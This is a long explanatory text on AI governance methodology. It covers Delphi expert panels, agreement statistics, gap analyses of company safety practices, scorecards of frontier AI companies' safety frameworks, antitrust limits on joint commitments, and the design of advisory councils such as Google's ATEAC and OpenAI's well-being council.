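Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which organisers question a panel anonymously several times and show it the group's answers and reasons between rounds. The method dates from the middle of the last century and works like this:

1. Define the population and recruit from it. Saeri and colleagues required two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.
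2. Write statements that are specific enough to disagree with, and try them out. In the 2026 study, six experts thought aloud while using a draft of the harm scale. The organisers then raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks were already costing more than $10 billion a year.
3. Decide what will count as consensus and how many rounds there will be.
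4. Have each panellist rate the statements privately and give reasons.
5. Show everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons, without names.
6. Let panellists revise their ratings, and ask those who do to explain why.
7. Stop after the planned number of rounds. Report the final spread, the number of people who dropped out and the reasons that still divide the panel.

Delphi studies keep experts anonymous because, in a meeting, they may keep their doubts to themselves if the most eminent psychiatrist speaks first. In a Delphi study, they see her argument without knowing it is hers.

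Suppose a safety team asks 20 clinicians whether they agree that "the chatbot should not mention a teenager's past self-harm unless the teenager raises it first". The team decides in advance that 75% agreement, or 15 of the 20, will count as consensus. In round one, 12 clinicians (60%) agree. They all then read one another's reasons, and in round two 16 (80%) agree, so the statement passes.

Without a fixed threshold, if only 14 of the 20 experts had agreed in round two, someone could have declared a consensus on the grounds that 70% is more than two-thirds. The team should also fix the number of rounds, since it could otherwise keep asking until the dissenters agreed out of fatigue.

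Dissenters may also drop out. If four of the eight clinicians who didn't agree in round one had dropped out, and nobody else had changed their answer, 12 of the remaining 16 would have agreed. That is exactly 75%, so the statement would have passed. The report should therefore compare the first-round answers of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed.

Even if 80% of a 20-person panel really agree, the share who agree in a much larger field could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92% if the panel were a random sample of that field. The true share is even less certain because the panel has read and discussed arguments that the rest of the field hasn't seen.

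### Persuasion and conformity

At least four clinicians changed their answers between rounds. Perhaps somebody described patients who stopped confiding in a service after it brought up an old disclosure, and this persuaded them. Or perhaps they saw that they were in the minority and gave in. The count can't distinguish between these explanations. Anonymity doesn't rule out the second, since people can feel pressure to conform when a chart shows that most of the group disagrees with them.

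The best place to start is the reasons they give. A clinician who writes "I hadn't considered that a parent might be reading over the teenager's shoulder" has probably been persuaded, whereas "happy to go with the group" is a clear sign of conformity. The team should also track individuals instead of totals. If six people moved towards the majority and two moved away from it, the total would still be 16, but the two who moved away must have had a reason other than wanting to fit in.

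With a larger panel, the team can test for conformity by showing a random half of the panel only the reasons and the other half both the reasons and the vote count. If people switch much more often when they can see the count, conformity explains some of the switching. The team can also ask everyone again privately a month later, when people who merely gave in may return to their earlier view.

The design of the form can also affect whether experts change their answers. To save time, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled later rounds with each expert's earlier answers. This made keeping an answer easier than changing it, which may have discouraged experts from drifting towards the group but may also have kept some from reconsidering.

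### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

A Delphi study measures how many people accept a statement. When experts judge a large number of separate cases, such as chatbot answers, the team also needs to know how consistently they judge them. Suppose two clinicians read the same 200 answers and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. They agree on 154, so their raw agreement is 77%.

Some of that would happen by luck. Say each clinician marks 60% of the answers acceptable. If they were marking at random in those proportions, they would both choose "acceptable" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both choose "unacceptable" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. They would therefore agree on 52% of the answers without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, shows how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

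kappa = (0.77 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.52

Their kappa was about 0.5, where 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agreed.

Correcting for chance is most useful when nearly all the answers are acceptable. Suppose each clinician marks 190 of the 200 answers acceptable and they agree on 184. Raw agreement is 92%, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Each clinician flagged ten answers as unacceptable, and only two of those were the same. Nearly all their agreement is about harmless answers, but the purpose of the exercise is to identify harmful ones. A team should always publish the full counts alongside either figure.

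### How far safety researchers agree on research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether ten AI safety researchers would judge work in their own field alike. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Chance alone would have given 50%, so the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.06. All the proposals came from the same system, and many may have been too similar in quality to rank easily. Even so, a company that asked two of these researchers which of two projects to fund would often have got opposite answers.

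Two people who have just talked may agree only because one of them gave way, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who had not been part of the conversation. Among judgements held with strong confidence, agreement with these outsiders rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the improvement didn't come from averaging their views. But for judgements at all levels of confidence, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Talking seems to have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were solid, though it didn't bring them closer together in general. The samples were small, and the 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons.

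Estimated agreement among safety researchers was 77% on a selected set of 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly and clearly preferred one proposal. Selecting pairs this way is sensible for testing AI models, the best of which scored 60%. But the 77% figure does not show how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general, because the selection removed most of the difficult cases.

The causes of disagreement are perhaps the most useful result for a safety team. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions, so the shares are approximate. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, in 6% both researchers found it confusing, and in 5% it was unclear how closely the proposal had to answer the question. In another 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Better materials and more careful reading might have prevented these disagreements,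 which make up more than a third of the total. The two largest causes were harder to address. Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave caused 23% of disagreements, and giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility caused 21%.

### When experts are split

Once a team has ruled out misunderstandings, it should find out whether its experts disagree about facts or about values. If they disagree about facts, a test may help. For instance, clinicians might disagree about whether teenagers feel watched when a chatbot recalls an old conversation. They could help design a study that asks teenagers, with proper consent and supervision.

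More data won't resolve a disagreement about values. Saeri and colleagues regard the disagreement in their results over who is exposed to a risk as mostly factual, but the disagreement over who should be responsible for it as mostly about where blame and liability ought to fall. One clinician may care most about preventing even one death, and another about not treating every unhappy teenager as a patient. Someone at the company has to choose between those priorities openly, and shouldn't describe the choice as a technical finding.

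When experts disagree, the decision-maker needs to see how they split. If ten clinicians would always bring up past self-harm and ten never would, the average is "sometimes", which none of them recommended. A better summary gives how many experts are on each side, the strongest argument for each position, and what evidence would change people's minds.

Often the company can't wait for that evidence, but it can compare the consequences of each possible mistake. If the chatbot gives reminders and they turn out to be harmful, some teenagers will get worse. If it doesn't give them and they would have helped, some teenagers won't be asked a useful question and others will have to repeat themselves. Unless clinicians think missing that question could be just as dangerous, the company should launch the memory feature without recall of self-harm and set a date to review the decision.

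Agreement among experts would make the decision easier, but experts can all be wrong together. They may have read the same few studies or trained in the same places, and separate reports sometimes share contributors. Stephen Casper, Ben Bucknall, Malcolm Murray and Kwan Yee Ng all contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the 2026 Singapore Consensus and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. This overlap is not improper in a small field, but it means that where the three documents agree, they don't count as three independent confirmations.

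Forecasts deserve particular caution because nobody can check them yet. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, and note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a proven forecasting record do. Agreement can also go out of date. Field warns that survey results from a few years ago may no longer hold because AI and opinions about it are changing so fast. For example, clinicians may be unanimous about the risks of chatbots but have formed their views using ones that couldn't remember earlier conversations.

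## Comparing company practice with expert consensus

Once a safety team knows which practices experts agree on, and how strongly, it can check how many the company already follows. Teams usually do this with a gap analysis, a line-by-line comparison of what a company does with what a chosen standard recommends. Most of the work is finding evidence for each practice, because people tend to remember things they intended to do as things the company already does.

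### The gap analysis, step by step

1. Choose a standard. Write down its version and date, along with those of the company policies to compare with it.
2. Split the standard into statements that someone could check. "Commission third-party audits" becomes separate statements about who does the audit, what they may see, how often they come and whether they may publish.
3. Attach internal evidence to each statement, such as a contract, a log or a dated report. A manager's assurance is not enough.
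4. Mark each statement met, partly met, unmet or rejected. "Rejected" means that the company has decided against the recommendation and has written down why.
5. Name an owner and a deadline for everything that is not fully met. The owner should be one person with the power to make the change.
6. Have an outsider pick a sample of the statements and check the evidence.

A company's score depends heavily on the standard used. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 practices on a UK government list and found that none met more than 82%. On a more demanding set of criteria, described below, the best company scored 34%. A team could also start from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists what companies' published policies have in common, such as a schedule for testing models. But that comparison would only show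 whether the company resembles its peers.

Suppose an invented company that makes a chatbot does its gap analysis in December 2026. It takes as its standard the practices in the 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, and splits them into 50 checkable statements. Five of the rows might look like this:

| Statement | Evidence | Mark | Owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release has a risk assessment dated before the launch decision | Assessments for 12 launches, one dated four days after launch | Partly met | Head of safety, 31 January |
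| People outside the product team attack each model before release | Red-team report and log of 412 attempts | Met | – |
| An outside organisation tests each model and may publish its findings | Testing contract, which requires company approval to publish | Partly met | General counsel, before renewal in March |
| The company has written down which test results would make it pause development | None; three managers say they "would obviously stop" | Unmet | Chief executive, 28 February |
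| The company tells rivals before it releases a powerful model | Written decision: this would reveal launch plans to competitors, so the company tells the government's testing centre instead | Rejected | General counsel, review in June |

The three managers may well mean what they say, but they might disagree about which result was bad enough, and they would have to settle that in the week before a launch. The rejected row also needs an owner, because the reason for rejecting it may stop applying.

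The outsider should concentrate on the statements marked "met", because a mistake there makes the company look better than it is. If three of 30 such statements are wrong, an outsider who checks ten at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one of the three. The company shouldn't choose the ten or know in advance which they will be.

### Scoring twelve companies from their own documents

Outsiders rarely see a company's logs and contracts, so they usually compare what it has published with a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) does this for twelve companies that published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. A safety framework is a company's policy for finding, judging and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage such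 risks.

They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the team gave a score, quotations from the framework, its reasoning and a suggested improvement. A safety team could copy this layout for its own gap analysis, since readers can use the quotations to challenge the scores.

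Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. These are the totals, together with the scores on two criteria that concern outsiders:

| Company | Overall | External auditors | Governing body outside the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 0% |
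| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | 0% |

A high score on external auditors requires a commitment to outside review of the company's risks, its controls and its compliance with its own framework. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest by committing to annual external audits. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of its compliance with the framework as a whole.

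Anthropic scored 75% on the criterion for governing bodies outside the board because it consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust on policy changes and sends the trust reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without explaining the term. The criterion requires oversight of decisions, so a council that only gives advice would not fully satisfy it.

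Each of these two criteria makes up only 2.5% of the total. A company that went from having no external auditors to a perfect score on that criterion would gain two and a half points, so the separate scores are more useful to readers interested mainly in outside review. Another criterion is whether the company promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and all twelve companies scored zero on it.

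A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives 51%. A company could therefore make much of the improvement by adopting commitments that others have already made. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment came from a company other than the five with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these five could learn from the others, but also that ambitious promises are easier to make when there is less pressure to carry them out.

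These scores measure companies against criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not against expert consensus. The researchers call the criteria aspirational, but many overlap with practices that experts supported in the 2023 survey. Anthropic's score is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

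The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Each expert graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

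Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or some gave a B and others a D.

Reviewers found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, even when outsiders had tested its models. That finding may be out of date for Anthropic and OpenAI, where embedded evaluators began work later, in the autumn.

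Some of the indicators measure agreement with the institute's outlook as much as safety, so a careful company could choose not to meet them. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's survey.

### Written promises and actual practice

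Both scorecards rely largely on what companies publish, so they sometimes give companies too little credit and sometimes too much. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, a search for risks that nobody has listed in advance, in a 2022 research paper. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because the company's framework didn't mention it and they couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them.

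The Future of Life Institute used somewhat more evidence, including benchmark results, incident records and a survey in which companies could describe unpublished practices, though only five of the nine replied. But it acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

The choice of evidence affects the rankings too. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments, but the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead.

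Outside scorecards can still show what a company has promised and whether it has weakened those promises since last year. Checking whether the company keeps them requires internal evidence. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them.

### When companies help to form the consensus

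Company practice can become expert consensus without anyone showing that it works, even if everyone involved is honest. Companies publish safety policies, researchers summarise what the policies have in common, and other experts cite the summary as good practice. The companies can then report that they follow good practice.

Companies also employ many of the experts, fund others and supply much of the data. Company staff made up about half the respondents to the 2023 survey, and the first Singapore Consensus drew on company research agendas. This is less of a problem in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, where few of the experts worked at frontier AI companies.

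Some outside scorecards have ties to the companies they grade or to each other. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's ranking and first on external auditors. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42 may have taken good advice, but the score warrants caution. The Future of Life Institute's own reviewers graded companies' safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. If both organisations rate a framework as weak, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two fully independent findings would be.

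The institute's reviewers treated payment from companies as a limit on the independence of outside testers, but the index also rewards companies for funding outside safety research. Although both judgements are reasonable, together they mean that a company can improve its grade by paying researchers whom others will then trust less.

Companies can fairly reply that the people closest to the systems know most about them. For example, OpenAI told the institute that it had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work, which outsiders could hardly have discovered for themselves. Employees' strong support for most safety practices in the 2023 survey also suggests that they don't always defend their employers' freedom to act.

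This is a good argument for asking insiders what happens and what is feasible. It is a much weaker argument for asking them how much risk the public should bear, because knowing the system gives them no special authority on that question and their employers have a lot to lose. Excluding insiders would waste their knowledge, so it is better to ask every expert about company pay and funding, and to report the answers of those who receive it separately from the rest.

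Suppose 30 of 40 experts accept a statement, which just meets a 75% threshold. Of the 16 experts with company ties, 15 accept it, but only 15 of the other 24 do, or 62.5%. The statement would have failed without the experts with ties. They may know something that the others don't, in which case they should be able to explain it. Company employees' support is also more persuasive when a rule would cost their employer money than when the company already follows it.

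### Adopting a recommendation together

A company may agree with a recommendation but be unwilling to follow it unless its rivals do the same. If the companies make a joint commitment to follow it, they may face problems under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow AI development. That day Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes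 their subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs allege that rival companies agreed to hold back. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. It is far from obvious that public statements of support amount to an agreement.

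The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Suppose experts recommend testing whether a model helps novices make a pathogen. If each company reads the recommendation and decides to run the test, the companies are acting independently. If they meet to work out a common method, they are setting a joint standard. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, considers this kind of cooperation often good for competition. But if they agree that none of them will release a model until all of them have passed the test, they are jointly restricting what customers can buy.

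American companies have little official guidance on what cooperation antitrust law allows. The antitrust agencies' 2000 guidelines contained safe harbours, which describe conduct that regulators will normally leave alone. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines, as the think tank ITIF notes in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked for views on new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged them to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity.

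An article in Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason the companies don't work together more. The concern is plausible, but a company that doesn't want to share what it knows could also use it as an excuse.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of antitrust experts which issues the new guidelines should address, and several began by calling for the return of safe harbours. The panel includes senior enforcers from seven administrations, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), so its members know how the agencies make decisions. But the Chamber chose them, so their answers can't show how opinion divides among antitrust specialists in general. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create safe harbours or copy the existing exemption for sharing information about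 cyberattacks, but adds that the agencies could issue guidance without waiting for Congress.

Until there is clearer guidance, each company is safest deciding separately and recording when and why it made its decision. A dated gap analysis is a good way to keep that record. Companies should keep launch dates, prices and computing plans out of safety meetings with rivals, and get legal advice before making any promise that depends on what a rival does.

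### When to depart from consensus

A company is sometimes right to reject what most experts recommend. It may have evidence they lacked, or a product that differs from the one they had in mind. It may have found another way to achieve the same goal, or following the recommendation may be illegal. For example, most clinicians might say a chatbot should never bring up a teenager's past self-harm, but base that view on chatbots without memory. A well-supervised trial of a chatbot with memory could justify a different decision, especially if the company showed the clinicians the results and some changed their minds.

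Rivals' failure to follow a practice is a weaker reason for a company to skip it. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The argument about added risk may be correct for one company at one moment, but if every company relies on it, each can cite the others to justify lowering its standards, and standards can fall across the industry.

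A company that departs from consensus should say which recommendation it is rejecting, what evidence it is relying on and what it will do instead. It should also name who made the decision, say what would change it and set a date to review it. The company should publish all of this before acting on the decision, except for details that would help an attacker.

Few companies come close. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, leaves nuclear risks and self-replicating AI out of its framework because, it says, research on them is still immature. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere only 10% for justifying its exclusions, and criticised it for not explaining how it reached that decision or what would change it. All twelve companies scored zero for explaining why they accept more risk than other industries do.

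Companies also depart from recommendations by weakening their earlier promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to pause unilaterally from its policy and explained its decision at length. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still thought the change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's explanation didn't settle whether it was right, but it gave critics reasons they could respond to, while xAI's critics had to guess at its reasons by comparing two versions of its framework.

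## Setting up an advisory body: members, mandate and authority

A company that regularly faces similar decisions may want an advisory body instead of new experts each time. Schuett and colleagues divide the design of such a body into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions, and its resources. They were writing about ethics boards at leading AI companies, but a company setting up a council of clinicians faces much the same questions.

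The company should answer these questions in a charter, which sets the body's terms, before it invites anyone to join. For example, the invented company that wants its chatbot to remember what teenagers tell it might now plan a youth council with nine members.

### Responsibilities

Schuett and colleagues suggest six jobs that an ethics board could do:

| Job | Reason to choose it | Main difficulty |
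|---|---|---|
| Advise the directors | Directors can replace senior managers but depend on them for information | The body usually can't make directors act |
| Oversee releases | A release is often the last good chance to stop a dangerous product | Members need time and expertise before every launch |
| Help to assess risks | Outsiders may notice hazards that staff have missed | Part-time members may manage only a quick check |
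| Review how the company manages risk | Some procedures look good on paper but don't work | It takes an auditor's skills and many hours |
| Interpret the company's principles | A vague promise gets a definite meaning | It achieves little if the principles are only for show |
| Hear from whistleblowers | Staff can report a flaw to someone outside their chain of command | A mistake could expose the employee |

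A body can do several of these jobs, but a council that meets four times a year for three hours has only 12 hours of meetings. The youth council should therefore advise on one kind of release. A narrow mandate also makes it harder for the company to use the council's name to reassure people about products the members have never seen. The clause might read:

> The Council advises the Company on how its chatbot treats users aged 13 to 17. The Company will consult the Council before it launches or substantially changes any feature that stores or recalls what these users say about their health. The Company will not suggest that the Council has reviewed anything else.

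### Legal structure

An internal advisory body consists of employees. They know whom to ask and how the company works in practice, but senior managers can disband the group at any time, and members who give unwelcome advice may damage their careers. An external body is legally separate and works with the company under a contract. It can speak more freely and could serve several companies, but it needs longer to learn how each one works.

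The simplest way to set up an external body is for the company to sign a contract with each adviser. This is quick, but the group usually has no legal existence of its own, so it can't hold money or enforce a promise. The company can instead contract with a separate non-profit that the advisers run or work for. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went further with its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content. Meta funds a trust and appoints the trustees. The trust then funds a separate company, which contracts with the Board's members. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to commit this strongly, because doing so reduces their control.

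A trust would be excessive for nine part-time advisers on one product. Individual contracts are good enough if the company can't end them all the moment the advice becomes awkward:

> Every member signs the same contract, and the Company publishes the text. The Company may close the Council only after giving six months' notice and publishing its reasons. During the notice period, members keep their pay and access to information and may publish a final report.

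### Listing expertise before names

It is tempting to start with distinguished people who are likely to say yes. A safer method is to list the questions the council will face, then the knowledge each one requires, and only then the people who have it. For the youth council, the list might look like this:

| Question | Knowledge needed | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when a chatbot mentions a past suicide attempt? | Suicide prevention | A clinician who has run a crisis service |
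| What can a 13-year-old understand and agree to? | Child development | A developmental psychologist |
| How often does the system mistake a joke for a disclosure? | Testing of AI systems | A researcher who evaluates language models |
| Would teenagers stop confiding in it? | Daily contact with young people | A youth worker |
| Who else could see the stored conversations? | Privacy law | A lawyer who specialises in children's data |

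Each subject needs at least two people. A suicide-prevention specialist who attends 80% of meetings will miss one in five. If there are two like this, and their absences are unrelated, only one meeting in 25 will have neither. Nine members can cover all five subjects twice if one member covers two.

Schuett and colleagues add seniority, diversity and public reputation to the criteria for choosing members. Directors may listen more readily to senior people, which matters when the body can only advise, but junior people often do the actual work. A celebrity attracts attention, which the company can use in its publicity whether or not it takes the body's advice.

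The first appointments matter most because later members usually join a body whose character is already fixed. Axon's directors chose the first members of its policing board, while Meta used a formation committee. A committee gives the task to people who have time to do it properly. Once the body is running, it is more independent if it picks its own new members. Meta's Oversight Board does this through a committee, and anyone can suggest a candidate.

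### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, presented it at a conference in San Francisco as an independent body that would review the company's projects and plans. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) described Google's hope that the council would help it avoid press scandals and employee protests, but the company faced both within a week.

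Google's AI ethics council had eight members, including Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter asking the company to remove her over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. The Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports that the inclusion of a drone company executive revived worries about military uses of AI. A third member, the academic Alessandro Acquisti, resigned because he did not think the council was the "right forum" for the ethical issues, according to Mobile World Live.

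Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The company wrote in an update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Google, 2019) that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted". *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* (Adams, 2019) reports that the members would have met four times that year.

Part of the failure was in how Google chose the members. There is a reasonable case for political breadth on a council like this, since people of every political view use Google's products. But Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that Google had asked the members about subjects such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias. Such bias can harm the groups whose rights James's critics thought she opposed. If Google had published a list of the expertise it needed before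 naming anyone, it could have defended each appointment on those grounds, or noticed that it couldn't. It could also have shown a shortlist in confidence to some employees and civil society organisations, who would probably have quickly raised the objections that newspapers later reported.

The mandate was just as weak. The council had four meetings to cover such broad questions that members had little chance of examining any product closely. Google had not linked its work to a decision that people could imagine it improving, so they argued almost entirely about whom the company had chosen to honour.

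### Pay, conflicts, terms and removal

A company can pay advisers nothing, cover their expenses, or pay them for their time. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and covered travel. A member who attended both of the year's official meetings received $15,000. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly get six-figure sums for part-time work, typically 15 to 20 hours a week.

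Unpaid advisers look more independent, but only some people can afford to work for nothing. A professor's university may let her give the time, while a youth worker may have to take unpaid leave. Paying everyone the same published daily rate, fixed for the whole term, is fairer and keeps the company from using pay to reward agreeable members. Some advisers donate their fees. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist who has advised both OpenAI and Google, gives any industry fees to charity, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Capturing the Digital Footprints of Video Game Play*. This removes the personal gain from the fee, but access to a company's staff and data can also be valuable to a researcher.

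Members should declare conflicts of interest beyond fees, including research grants, shares, their own businesses, and work for competitors. For example, a clinician who sells a mental-health app might gain if a rival chatbot became more cautious. She may still be the best person to ask about teenagers in crisis, but she should leave the room when the council discusses whether the chatbot should recommend apps.

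Fixed terms make it easier to part with someone without a quarrel. Oversight Board members serve for three years and can renew twice, up to nine years in all. Long service builds knowledge, but a person who has advised a company for nine years may have started to think like its staff. Schuett and colleagues argue that removal during a term should require a special majority and a serious reason, and that a body should never remove members for the substance of their decisions. The youth council's clause could combine these points:

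> Members serve three-year terms and may renew once. The Company pays all of them the same published daily rate. Each January they publish their employers, grants, investments and paid work for other technology companies, and they withdraw from any discussion where these create a conflict of interest. A member who accepts a job at the Company leaves the Council that day. The Council may remove a member by a two-thirds vote for breaking this charter, but never for the member's advice. The Company keeps a dated public list of everyone who joins or leaves.

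### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI grew out of informal advice that the company sought from several future members individually during 2025, for instance on its planned parental controls. OpenAI first mentioned the council publicly on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The members would advise on products, research and policy, and OpenAI would remain accountable for its choices.

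OpenAI named the council's eight members on 14 October, a week after they had met in person. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists them. David Bickham and Mathilde Cerioli study how technology affects children. Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary and David Mohr work on technology and mental health. Sara Johansen founded Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic, and Przybylski studies video games and well-being. Robert Ross, a former paediatrician, had already served on OpenAI's nonprofit commission.

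OpenAI said the council would give advice, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. The company did not say in its announcement how long members would serve, whether it paid them, whether they could publish their advice, or whether it would answer them in writing. It did say that it remained responsible for its decisions, which made the limits of the council's authority clear well before the dispute over ChatGPT's adult mode.

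The council's membership had an obvious gap, which Ars Technica pointed out in a headline: *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. OpenAI could fairly reply that its separate network of physicians included specialists in psychiatry and crisis intervention. But a company chooses what to ask such a network, whereas OpenAI had invited the council to pose its own questions. A suicide-prevention specialist on the council would have been well placed to ask one that nobody at the company had thought of. If OpenAI had published a list of the expertise it wanted, outsiders could also have seen whether it had left suicide prevention to the network on purpose.

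The membership has since changed. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's announcement lists six people, without Johansen and Przybylski. By August, Johansen was OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to the company's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). Przybylski's profile in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* listed him as a current member in early 2026, but a later version gives 2025 as the year he advised the council. None of these pages explains why the two names were removed.

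The announcement still has its original date, and OpenAI still calls the people listed in it the "initial group", so a new reader would conclude that the council started with six members. A dated list of arrivals and departures would have prevented this with almost no effort.

### How the body makes decisions

Schuett and colleagues expect nearly all boards to vote, and the voting rule can affect the result. Suppose a body has ten members and seven attend. If a recommendation needs a majority of those present, four people, or 40% of the membership, can adopt it. If it needs a majority of all members, six of the seven must agree. The stricter rule makes it harder to act, but also harder to claim support that doesn't exist. A very high threshold, or a high quorum (the minimum number who must attend), can leave a body unable to recommend anything.

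When a body only advises, its vote count and reasons are more useful to the company than the result. A 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote both produce a recommendation, but a sensible company would treat them very differently.

Members also need the power to call a meeting. If only the company can do so, the council may learn about an emergency from the news. The youth council's clause might read:

> A recommendation needs the support of a majority of all members. The Council sends the Company the vote, the reasons on each side and any written dissent. The Council meets every three months, and any three members may call an extra online meeting with two days' notice.

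A company can make an advisory body's votes binding by signing a contract to follow its decisions, perhaps with a penalty for breaking it. Even then, nobody can physically make the company comply, and the worst legal consequence is having to pay for the breach. Advisers without such a contract can still publish their views or resign, and employees or shareholders may press the company to follow their advice.

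### Resources: DeepMind Health's reviewers

An advisory body's funding and access to information largely determine what it can find out. Google's DeepMind set up an unusually generous arrangement in 2016, when it started a health business and asked nine people to review its work. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the company had picked people with a reputation for integrity "who could be angry and critical".

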